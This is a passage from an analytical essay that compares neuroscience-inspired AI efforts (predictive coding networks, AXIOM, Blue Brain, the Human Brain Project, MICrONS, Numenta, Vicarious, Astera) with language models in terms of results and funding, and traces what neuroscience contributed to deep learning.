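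In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers with a technique borrowed from ordinary deep learning, which scales each hidden layer's signals according to the network's width and depth. In their deepest networks, this meant dividing the signals by about 256. The scaling keeps signals from exploding or fading as they pass through the layers. The networks still needed one settling step per hidden layer, and they became less accurate with only one step in total.

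These very deep networks classified about 98% of handwritten digits and about 89% of small pictures of clothes correctly. Pinchetti and colleagues had already done slightly better on both with only three hidden layers. So Innocenti and colleagues showed that predictive coding can train a very deep network without breaking down, but not that the extra depth is useful.

Harder tests followed in 2026. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their method nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, then slightly away from it, and learns from the difference between the states the network settles into after each nudge. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images,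 compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The 13.23% error rate was better than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, but AlexNet had achieved its result 14 years earlier, in 2012.

Five months later, Salvatori and Forasassi tried to get the benefits of depth without stacking layers (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026). They joined the ends of a shallow network into a loop, so a signal can go round many times while the network settles. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, one version took longer to settle when a puzzle needed a longer chain of deductions. Another version, with only 105,000 adjustable numbers, solved 85.7% of puzzles in a single attempt, and 99.3% when it tried each puzzle 1,024 times with the digits relabelled and kept its most confident answer.

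Settling also helped track a small drone. In *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, Potter and Rhodes (2026) trained a network to predict the drone's flight from its motor speeds. After two seconds without correction, the network's estimate of the drone's position was off by 0.81 metres on average. When the network received the drone's true state every tenth of a second, settling after each correction cut the error to 0.40 metres, while simply resetting the network to the new state cut it to 0.56. With only one correction a second, settling had very little advantage.

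These are the best answers to the dilemma so far, because the settling is useful after training. However, Salvatori and Forasassi also proved that their loop settles to the same state as a deep equilibrium model, an existing type of network that engineers train by other means. Engineers can therefore build a network that computes for longer on harder problems without using predictive coding.

### Training language models by predictive coding

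Transformers were a particular problem for predictive coding. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each earlier word a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Standard predictive coding treats each number as varying independently around its prediction, which is a poor description of numbers with a fixed total.

Pinchetti, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions*, solved this by measuring errors between whole probability distributions. They trained a single-block transformer on 200,000 sentences. It reached a perplexity of 175.9 (lower is better), compared with 162.6 when trained with backpropagation and 590 with standard predictive coding. The sentences came from a collection of nearly a billion words. Google's researchers had reached a perplexity of 30.0 on the same collection in 2016, and they measured it per whole word, which is harder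 than per word fragment.

By 2026 predictive coding had caught up with backpropagation in very small models. Potter and Rhodes trained a recurrent network with 1.3 million parameters to predict the next byte of Wikipedia text. Standard predictive coding needed 2.020 bits per character because it ignored how each weight had affected the network's earlier states. Adding a running record of those effects lowered this to 1.865, compared with 1.864 for backpropagation. The same change raised a translation network's score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, from 4.75 to 20.23, compared with 20.29 for backpropagation. Potter and Rhodes also proved that under certain assumptions the improved method changes the weights exactly as backpropagation does.

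Salvatori and Forasassi's circular transformer had 8.7 million parameters and a training set of 48.1 million tokens. Its perplexity was 12.96 on simple children's stories and 110.83 on Wikipedia text. The same looped network trained as a deep equilibrium model had slightly higher perplexities, 13.33 and 112.59. Salvatori and Forasassi didn't compare the circular transformer with a standard transformer. Each update took 150 to 400 calculation steps after the first settling. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 20,000 times as many parameters and over 6,000 times as much training text.

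We can estimate what GPT-3 would have cost to train by predictive coding. About a third of its 3 × 10^23 FLOP went on running the network forwards and two thirds on backpropagation's backward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers. With one settling step per layer, each as expensive as a backward pass, the total would be

10^23 + 96 × (2 × 10^23) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. On this estimate, the extra computing would have delayed a predictive coding GPT-3 by about three years, if the method worked at that scale, which nobody has shown. Five settling steps, the number that worked best for the 2022 transformer, would have taken less than four times as much computing as backpropagation, but an error can't cross GPT-3's 96 layers in five steps.

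More money would probably have helped. The field was small, many of its researchers tested their ideas on different tasks, and until recently they lacked fast software. A larger group might have reached the results of 2026 several years earlier. But much of the progress came from reusing network designs, starting values and training methods developed for backpropagation. A predictive coding programme in 2015 would have had fewer of these to borrow, and the transformer didn't exist yet. If the programme had succeeded with text, it would have produced a language model that was more expensive to train than one using backpropagation.

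### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference is a larger departure from language models because it also covers how to act. A program considers possible plans and prefers those with a high value of

expected information gain + expected preference for the outcomes

Friston's expected free energy is this sum with the sign reversed. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Looking inside one box doesn't win the prize, but it gives one bit of information, so a program may look before it chooses. The program therefore has a built-in reason to explore, which engineers often have to add to systems that learn from reward alone.

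The difficulty is that the program needs a model of the world good enough to predict what each plan would reveal. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an attempt by VERSES, a company where Friston was chief scientist, to learn such a model very quickly. AXIOM plays simple video games from their pixels, using a model with three main parts:

- One divides the image into objects and adds new ones as they appear.
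- Another learns typical kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing.
- A third learns how objects affect one another, and how actions and rewards depend on them.

AXIOM updates its model after every frame by a form of Bayesian inference, without backpropagation. Its developers allowed it 10,000 interactions per game, less than six minutes of play at 30 interactions per second. AXIOM generally learned faster than DreamerV3 and BBF, two deep learning systems that learn games from reward.

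AXIOM's developers also designed the test, a set of games called Gameworld 10k, for the sensible reason that they wanted to measure how much a program can learn from very little play. But a game in which a few objects fall, slide and bounce is close to ideal for a program built on the assumption that the world consists of such objects. Like Monty, AXIOM learns quickly partly because its designers gave it true assumptions, whereas DreamerV3 and BBF had to learn about objects from play.

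Games designed by someone else would be a better test, especially if some of the rules had nothing to do with moving objects. ARC Prize's games, which come without instructions, would be a good choice. Even if AXIOM scored very well on them, it would still have the same problem as Monty, since nobody knows what to build in for subjects such as law.

### Is next-word prediction already predictive processing?

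If predictive processing means only predicting inputs and learning from the errors, language models already do it. A model's error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next word, so the error is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. This error is the surprise, the first term of Friston's free energy. A standard language model calculates the probability directly, without first inferring hidden causes, so there is no second term. Its initial training reduces average surprise about as directly as any method could.

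The similarity largely ends there:

| | Predictive processing in the brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | activity at the level below, often at the same moment | the next piece of text |
| Where errors arise | at every level | at the output |
| Before it responds | activities settle as signals pass up and down | signals pass through the layers once for each piece of text |
| How it learns | from nearby errors | by backpropagation through the whole network |
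| Who chooses its data | partly the brain, by acting | mostly the developers |

In Rao and Ballard's theory, the signal sent from lower to higher areas of the brain is mainly prediction error. A language model in use takes the next word as a new input, whether or not it predicted that word, without calculating how wrong its prediction was or passing that error upwards.

The last row has become less true since 2024. AI agents now search the web, run programs and carry out experiments, so they choose some of what they see. Supporters of active inference can fairly say they were right that acting is important, but developers taught agents to do it mostly by rewarding success, without using the theory or calculating an expected free energy.

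Whether predictive processing came first therefore depends on how loosely we define it. It did on the loosest definition, but that definition also includes every weather-forecasting program that learns from its errors. Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could guess the next letter of English text in 1951, long before Rao and Ballard's paper. A transformer trained by backpropagation isn't neuroscience-inspired AI, even if some of its activity resembles recordings from the brain.

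## Case histories of the large brain projects and what their money bought

A few brain projects had far more money than the small groups behind HTM, Monty and predictive coding, and until about 2018 the largest had more to spend than the people building language models. If lack of money held the brain-derived routes back, these projects should have come closest to general intelligence. Their researchers produced brain atlases, simulation software and a detailed map of a piece of mouse cortex, but nothing that could do most human cognitive work.

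### Blue Brain

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project ran in Lausanne from 2005 to 2024 with funding from the Swiss government. More than 350 people worked there, according to the project's *Press Resources*. They modelled 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion synapses, less than half of a mouse's total.

The Blue Brain Project's leaders described its end as "mission accomplished". According to the project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, they meant that they had overcome most of the major obstacles to assembling model mouse brains semi-automatically. The software had to infer most of the connections because it had no wiring map. A team can overcome those obstacles without producing a model that finds food or learns a maze. Schons is more reserved, and writes that several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

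Blue Brain had nearly two decades, a large staff and a founder with a clear plan, but it lacked measurements, such as which neurons in a mouse are connected. More programmers could have improved the software, but they couldn't have supplied this data.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram's second project, the Human Brain Project, was much larger. Swissinfo's *Brain project gets green light for EU funding* reported in 2013 that the European Union had chosen it for a grant worth more than €1 billion over ten years. The original proposal promised to provide computing tools for neuroscientists and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram repeated his 2009 promise of a simulated human brain within a decade. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved,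 doubts that anyone would have funded the project without such an ambitious goal.

In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains perceive, remember and decide, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter telling the European Commission that the project was badly run and had partly lost its scientific direction. The number of signatures later rose to several hundred. In February 2015 the project's board dissolved the executive committee. A month later, a group of 27 mediators published a report recommending that the project set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, do fewer things and bring cognitive neuroscience back. The project's new leaders agreed to these recommendations.

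By the time the project ended in September 2023, more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions had worked on it and published over 3,000 papers. They built a 3D atlas of about 200 brain areas and an online platform, EBRAINS, for sharing data and running simulations. Some made personalised models of epileptic brains, and a clinical trial with 356 patients was testing whether these could help surgeons find where seizures start. Others turned the existing SpiNNaker machine into a service for outside researchers, or worked on e-prop, a learning rule for spiking networks that approximates backpropagation.

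Opinions of the Human Brain Project vary widely. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) reviewed it for the European Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* and praised it highly. They reported that it had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. But they also wrote that scientists still don't fully understand the human brain, and that work on linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Organisers and critics both complained of fragmentation, which Markram said arose because some neuroscientists weren't ready to unite behind a single vision.

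The project received €607 million instead of the promised €1 billion, and only €406 million of that came from the EU. The missing €393 million, which supporters of the funding explanation could blame, would have paid for imaging a mouse brain but only a small part of the proofreading, by the Wellcome Trust's later estimate. It would have fallen far short of paying for a map of a human brain.

Still, the Human Brain Project is a weaker test of the funding explanation than its size suggests. It did not produce an emulation with its €607 million, but its members spent much of that money on medical tools, databases and robotics, which had little to do with copying a particular brain. Nobody spent close to the full amount on trying to make an emulation.

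### MICrONS

The MICrONS programme is a better test for neuroscience-inspired AI, because its sponsors wanted to find better algorithms by studying the cortex. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, committed $100 million over five years to three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Individual contracts were fairly modest, with $12 million going to Carnegie Mellon University (Spice, 2016) and $18.7 million to the Allen Institute.

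The goals of IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* included learning a new category from one example, grouping unlabelled data and identifying what is in a complicated scene, all with near-human proficiency. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme at its launch, thought brain maps would help researchers turn theories of the cortex into working code. If a theory held that the cortex estimates probabilities, for example, a programmer would still have to make millions of choices to implement it, and most combinations would work badly. If researchers could read the right settings from real cortex, they would have only a small number of programs left to try.

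David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who was not involved in MICrONS, thought the teams might well succeed in recording and mapping the tissue but was "a little more skeptical" that anyone could transfer the results to artificial networks.

The MICrONS teams mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, a major achievement, but their algorithms were less impressive. IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that in 2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art for the first time, but it doesn't name the task or give a score. By the end, the teams had delivered programs that coped better with noise in difficult images, which is useful but far from learning as people do. Meanwhile, OpenAI had built GPT-3 without using research on mouse cortex.

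The five years were probably too short to test Vogelstein's idea. The researchers published the map only in 2025, with most of its neurons not yet proofread. A larger budget would have produced the map sooner, but it would have produced the algorithms sooner only if researchers can work out a learning rule from a wiring map. No algorithm drawn from this map has yet rivalled backpropagation.

### Numenta and Vicarious

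The two companies that worked hardest on turning theories of the cortex into products had very different resources. Numenta stayed small. In 2024 the Gates Foundation gave it $2.7 million to develop software based on Jeff Hawkins's theory (Quach 2024, *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*). Hawkins said in the same article that he would have built brain-based AI 20 or 40 years earlier if he had known how, and that he now does.

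If Hawkins's account is accurate, Numenta lacked understanding for most of its history, and more money would have helped only by speeding up the search for a theory. I am cautious about the second half of the quote because in 2014 he also expected to finish within five years.

In January 2025 the Thousand Brains Project became an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees, according to Business Wire, while Numenta continued to apply its neuroscience to deep learning. Lack of money may therefore be why Monty is so small.

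That is a much less likely reason for what happened to Vicarious. From its founding in 2010, the company raised $250 million from Jeff Bezos, Samsung and other investors, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. Its program for reading CAPTCHAs attracted a lot of attention in 2017, but its business became renting out robots that automated tasks for other firms. In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious. The American Bazaar notes that the price was never disclosed. Most of the team that moved went to Intrinsic, and a smaller group joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with Dileep George. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the sale.

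Vicarious had funding for 12 years, but it may not have been free to spend all of it on general intelligence. Investors eventually want revenue, and box-packing robots can provide some. A language-model company faced the same pressure, but each improvement in its research also improved its product, which was a big advantage.

### Who was richer, and when

Research on language models was cheap before 2018. Google trained the larger version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and OpenAI trained its first GPT in about a month, also on eight chips. OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017, roughly a quarter of its total spending, and language was only one of its interests. The Human Brain Project's income averaged about $67 million a year, twice OpenAI's total spending in 2017.

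By 2020 the gap had narrowed or reversed, depending on what we count. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a simulated childhood, enough chips to train GPT-3 in three months would have cost about $12 million. The Human Brain Project's total income could have bought roughly 50 such sets. But OpenAI also had to pay its staff and run many smaller experiments. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, a few months after OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs.

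After ChatGPT, language model companies spent far more than the large brain projects had. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. At that rate, 13 days of its research spending would cover the Human Brain Project's entire ten-year budget. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure almost quadrupled in a year, to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

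| Period | Brain projects | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Human Brain Project, $67 million a year; Vicarious, $21 million; MICrONS, $20 million | OpenAI in 2017, about $30 million for all its work |
| Around 2020 | Human Brain Project, still about $67 million a year | chips for GPT-3, about $12 million; Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, $1 billion |
| 2025–26 | Astera, a new funder, at least $100 million a year | OpenAI in 2025, $34 billion; Anthropic's computing in half of 2026, $8.9 billion |

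The funding figures for the brain projects are averages over each project's full duration. They suggest that these projects became poorly funded compared with language models only after language models had shown results.

This comparison is flawed because we chose the winner in hindsight. In 2017 nobody knew that the transformer would matter so much, and large companies were paying for hundreds of other deep learning projects, most of which produced little of importance. DeepMind alone spent roughly $440 million that year. Deep learning as a whole may have had more money than brain-derived AI well before 2018. However, Schons estimates that funders worldwide spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, or $800 million a year, although few of the recipients were trying to build an intelligent machine.

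Most of the money for deep learning also came after its results. Three researchers trained AlexNet on just two graphics cards, and companies began to invest heavily after it succeeded in 2012.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people were working directly on brain emulation. A field that small can still produce a demonstration that attracts others, if it has an idea that works at small scale. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and four wrote the paper on the first GPT.

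### Was the money badly spent?

It is largely fair to object that these projects wasted their money, and that their record therefore shows little about what good spending could have achieved. The Human Brain Project's funds came in four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each, which made it hard to keep a large team on a single difficult problem. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who wasn't part of the project, complained that it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

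A former manager of MICrONS argues in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that even the map of the female fly's brain was almost never made, because it depended on three unusual funders whose interests happened to fit together. The article proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion, permanent engineers and clear milestones. Zanichelli and colleagues also want new kinds of organisation, including focused research organisations, which are independent teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset.

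But bad management is a less convincing explanation for the whole group than for the Human Brain Project alone. Blue Brain, MICrONS and Vicarious were organised in very different ways, and none of them found a general learning method. Blue Brain had one leader and one plan. MICrONS had a five-year deadline and competing teams, much like the model its former manager recommends, and it delivered the map, better mapping tools and 12 spin-out companies that raised $170 million. Vicarious was a start-up that could hire and change direction quickly.

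Early predictions are also useful, because it is easy to say money was badly spent after a project has failed. In 2013, many neuroscientists thought the plan to simulate a human brain was far-fetched, and Mumford doubted the last step of MICrONS before the work had properly begun. These critics expected a lack of knowledge to hold the projects back before a lack of money did.

A wiser funder pursuing emulation with €607 million in 2013 could have paid for a hand-traced fly brain and an earlier atlas of the worm's signals, with most of the money left for better microscopes and ways to record living brains. That would have been a much better use of the money, but biologists still wouldn't have had a working model of a mammal, let alone a person.

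The objection is stronger for neuroscience-inspired AI. A funder could have given ten groups with rival theories €60 million each, required them to run their systems on the same tests as ordinary deep networks, and moved money towards the groups whose systems improved fastest with more computing power. None of these projects did that, so we can't learn from them what would have happened.

### Astera's billion

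The Astera Institute, a private research organisation in California, is now running something closer to that experiment, though with one main team instead of ten. In December 2025 it committed at least $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for explaining how neurons represent faces (Astera, 2025). Two months later its co-founder announced that Dileep George would lead its work on general intelligence, with over $1 billion in support over a decade (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). The announcements don't make clear whether the billion includes the $600 million.

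Tsao hypothesizes that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining simple units according to rules, similar to how a language combines words. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons, work out the units and rules, and then write new patterns into the brain to see whether they produce the expected perceptions. George's team will try to use such findings in systems that plan, remember and keep learning from experience. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, its AI researchers don't have to raise money, make a profit or publish, which removes several pressures that may have hurt earlier projects.

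A billion dollars would pay for only 19 days of OpenAI's research at its 2025 rate. But spread over ten years, it comes to $100 million a year, more than three times what OpenAI spent in 2017, the year before the first GPT. If money was the main thing missing, that should be enough to produce a demonstration that persuades others to invest.

Astera measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than AI, but gives no dates. Language models keep catching up on such tasks, as they did on ARC Prize's games, so a comparison with an ordinary deep network given the same data and computing power would be more informative.

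The end of 2030 seems a fair date for a first assessment. It would be strong evidence for the funding explanation if George's team had by then built a system that beats such a network on a wide range of tasks its designers didn't plan for, and keeps its lead when both get a hundred times more computing power. The team would also have to show that removing the brain-derived parts eliminates the advantage. If Astera has spent its billion by 2036 and has only narrow successes like the CAPTCHA program, the explanation will look much weaker.

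If George succeeds with a theory that was already in print in 2015, then the field had probably lacked money and patience. If he succeeds only after Tsao's recordings reveal something new, then the field had lacked knowledge, which an earlier funder might not have been able to buy. Astera says that technology limited neuroscience for decades and that this barrier has only now largely fallen.

We would learn more about what was possible in 2015 if George and Tsao failed than if they succeeded. They have faster chips and better recording tools than a team would have had then, and language models that can write much of their code. If they can't build general intelligence from the brain with these advantages and a billion dollars, a team with the same money in 2015 would very probably have failed too.

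## The historical record of what neuroscience gave to deep learning

Some neuroscientists would say that a brain-derived route has already succeeded, because language models are neural networks. The former manager of MICrONS wrote in The Transmitter that architectures inspired by neural circuits had revolutionised AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes the history of AI as borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting", and turning them into algorithms. The psychologist Samuel Gershman disagrees, concluding in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain* (2024) that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. The original papers support Gershman more than Zador, at least for language models.

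### Neurons that learn

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published the first artificial neuron in 1943. They knew that a real neuron either fires or doesn't, so they treated firing as "true" and silence as "false", and showed that networks of such units could compute logical functions. In modern notation, a unit with inputs x_i, connection weights w_i and a threshold θ gives

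y = 1 if Σ w_i x_i ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Neuroscience clearly supplied this idea, but the idea also influenced ordinary computers. John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design cited only McCulloch and Pitts, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out. Descent from their paper is therefore not enough to make a machine brain-inspired.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, learned from its mistakes instead. In the best-known version, each weight changes by

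Δw_i = η(t − y)x_i

where t is the right answer and η sets the size of the step. If the unit fires when it should be silent, the weight of every active input falls. Rosenblatt offered the perceptron as a model of the brain, though nobody had seen a real neuron follow this rule. So neuroscience and psychology supplied the idea that a network stores what it has learned in its connections, as language models still do, but the rule itself was an invention.

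### The visual cortex and convolution

The convolutional network is the best example of engineers copying what neuroscientists had measured. In papers from 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. "Simple" cells responded to a line at a particular angle in a particular place. "Complex" cells responded to a line at a particular angle anywhere within a small area, as if each combined the outputs of several simple cells.

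In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer in Japan, built the neocognitron, which alternated layers modelled on the visual cortex's simple and complex cells and could recognise a pattern even when it moved. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Its first layer had 768 units, each connected to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so separate weights for every unit would have meant 19,200 weights. They made all 64 units that detected the same feature share their weights, which left 12 sets of 25, or 300. A brain can't share weights this way, because each neuron has its own synapses.

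*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) suggests that AI was slow to use Hubel and Wiesel's discovery because neuroscientists and AI researchers had too little contact. That may explain some of the delay before 1989. But LeCun had a working network that year, 23 years before AlexNet, and he mostly lacked data and computing power.

Standard language models benefited indirectly from Hubel and Wiesel's work. They don't use convolution to process text, but AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, was a convolutional network.

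### Backpropagation and reinforcement learning

Neuroscience played no part in backpropagation, which is an efficient way of applying the chain rule from calculus. Control engineers used similar calculations in the early 1960s. Paul Werbos described the algorithm for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives neuroscience some credit because neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what backpropagation meant for intelligence. They studied parallel distributed processing, the idea that thought arises from many simple units working at once. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* traces large language models back to the same principles.

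The closest ancestor of language models from this tradition is probably a network that Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, described in 1990. He trained it to predict the next word in short sentences made from 29 words. Its internal activity came to separate nouns from verbs, and living things from objects, although nobody had labelled the words. This is good evidence that people who studied the mind helped to invent language models, but Elman's network drew very little on measurements of brains.

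Neuroscientists haven't confirmed that brains use backpropagation. One objection was that the algorithm seemed to need return connections that exactly mirrored the forward ones. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that fixed, random return connections could work. Like the work on predictive coding, this makes it more plausible that brains do something similar, but doesn't show that any brain does.

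Reinforcement learning came partly from research on animal behaviour, and recordings from the brain confirmed it afterwards. Suppose a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell. It may start to respond to the light even if no food has ever followed it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explained this in 1981 with a learner that updates its predictions from one moment to the next. In the later standard form, its error is

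δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, V is the predicted future reward and γ discounts the future. If the bell has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0 and γ is 1, then the bell's arrival after the light gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The light gains value without any food.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fire when the monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey learns that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and they stop firing if the juice doesn't come. But Sutton and Barto had already published their model in 1981, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program had used a similar method in 1959.

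Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to follow instructions and reason. OpenAI's 2022 method for teaching models to follow instructions included a learned estimate of future reward, like V. This estimate is the part of the method that most resembles dopamine, but it is optional. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, without one, and instead compared each answer with other answers to the same question.

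### Attention, the transformer and scaling

Attention is the ingredient whose name suggests the strongest connection with the brain. For each piece of text, a transformer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of numbers. It scores each earlier piece j by q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the lists, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight_j = exp(score_j) ÷ Σ exp(score)

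Two earlier pieces with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted average of their values.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced an earlier version of attention for translation in 2014, because existing networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of school translation exercises, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts, so the inspiration came from a person's behaviour and barely from neuroscience. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the work.

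Supporters of neuroscience have two better arguments. Hassabis and colleagues note that models of visual attention inspired networks that process one part of an image at a time, and that in 1982 John Hopfield brought the idea of retrieving a memory by its content to AI from models of the brain. In 2020 a group in Linz, Austria, showed that transformer attention is mathematically equivalent to one step of a modernised Hopfield network. But the transformer had appeared three years earlier, so the equivalence is evidence of a resemblance but doesn't show that transformer attention came from Hopfield's work. Zador and colleagues themselves say only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" the attention in networks.

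The transformer's inventors removed recurrence, the loops that carry a network's activity from one moment to the next, even though brains are full of them. They did this because a recurrent network must process words in order, whereas a transformer can train on all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. The Transmitter calls the result strikingly un-brain-like, since a transformer has no internal representation of time and has to attach a position to each word. The transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be difficult for neurons.

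Neuroscience also played no part in OpenAI's scaling laws. The size of the brain had encouraged people such as Hans Moravec to expect that intelligence would need a lot of computing, but it was no basis for predicting how quickly a language model would improve.

| Ingredient | Main early work | Contribution of neuroscience | In today's language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943 | supplied the idea | yes, much changed |
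| Learning by changing connections | 1949–58 | supplied the idea, with psychology | yes |
| Convolution | 1959–89 | supplied the layout | rarely |
| Backpropagation | 1974–86 | none | yes |
| Learning from predicted reward | 1959–81 | confirmed it later; psychology helped supply it | sometimes |
| Attention | 2014 | loose analogy at most | yes |
| Transformer | 2017 | none | yes |
| Scaling laws | 2020 | none | yes |

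Neuroscience's larger contributions to deep learning are all at least 60 years old, and what distinguishes a language model from the neural networks of 1990 came almost entirely from engineering.

### DeepMind's bet on neuroscience

DeepMind is an important test because it had money, computers and an interest in the brain. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience. In a 2017 paper, Hassabis and colleagues argued that there are vastly many possible designs for an intelligent machine and very few of them work. The brain is the only proof that any does, so it is a sensible place to look for ideas. It can also help a laboratory choose between ideas it already has, because an algorithm that works poorly is probably worth more engineering if the brain seems to rely on it.

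"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" (Hassabis et al., 2017) focuses on what the brain computes and by what method, and treats the biological details as less important. Blue Brain, by contrast, tried to copy the brain's circuits. This focus makes the paper's claim that neuroscience contributed to AI easier to defend, but the paper also counts psychology as part of neuroscience, which accounts for much of the credit it gives the field.

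The best-known example given by Hassabis and colleagues is DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which stored past experiences and replayed them during training. They wrote that theories of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had directly inspired this technique, called experience replay. That may be true of DeepMind's work, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992 as a way to learn more from each trial, so a team that knew nothing about the hippocampus could have used it too.

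Elastic weight consolidation has a better claim. It followed evidence that some synapses become harder to change after an animal learns a task. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, the program minimises

L_B + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The first term is the error on B. The second pulls each weight θ_i back towards its value after task A, like a spring that is stiffer if the weight was important for A (a large F_i). This made the network forget less. DeepMind also built a network with a separate memory it could read and write, modelled partly on theories of human working memory. This network could find routes on an underground map. Neither technique became a standard part of language models.

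"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", a DeepMind paper, appeared in July 2017, a month after the transformer, and predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable". DeepMind still had a neuroscience team and a director of neuroscience research two years later, according to DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019). But its most influential work on language models was a 2022 engineering study, in which its researchers trained over 400 models to find out how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then beat an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

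In an early 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said neuroscience had provided "directional clues" in the earlier days. Five years before, he would have said that learning abstract concepts might need another breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, but large models seemed to learn them without one. By the time of the interview, DeepMind was putting about half its effort into scaling and the other half into new designs.

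In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's language model (Fortune, 2026). In a second report that month, Fortune (2026) said that the laboratory had organised itself more tightly around Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was displacing open-ended science. Google had every reason to use a better idea from neuroscience, but evidently hadn't found one that could compete. This doesn't prove that neuroscience had nothing left to offer, because competition with OpenAI and Anthropic explains much of the change.

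### The call for more neuroscience

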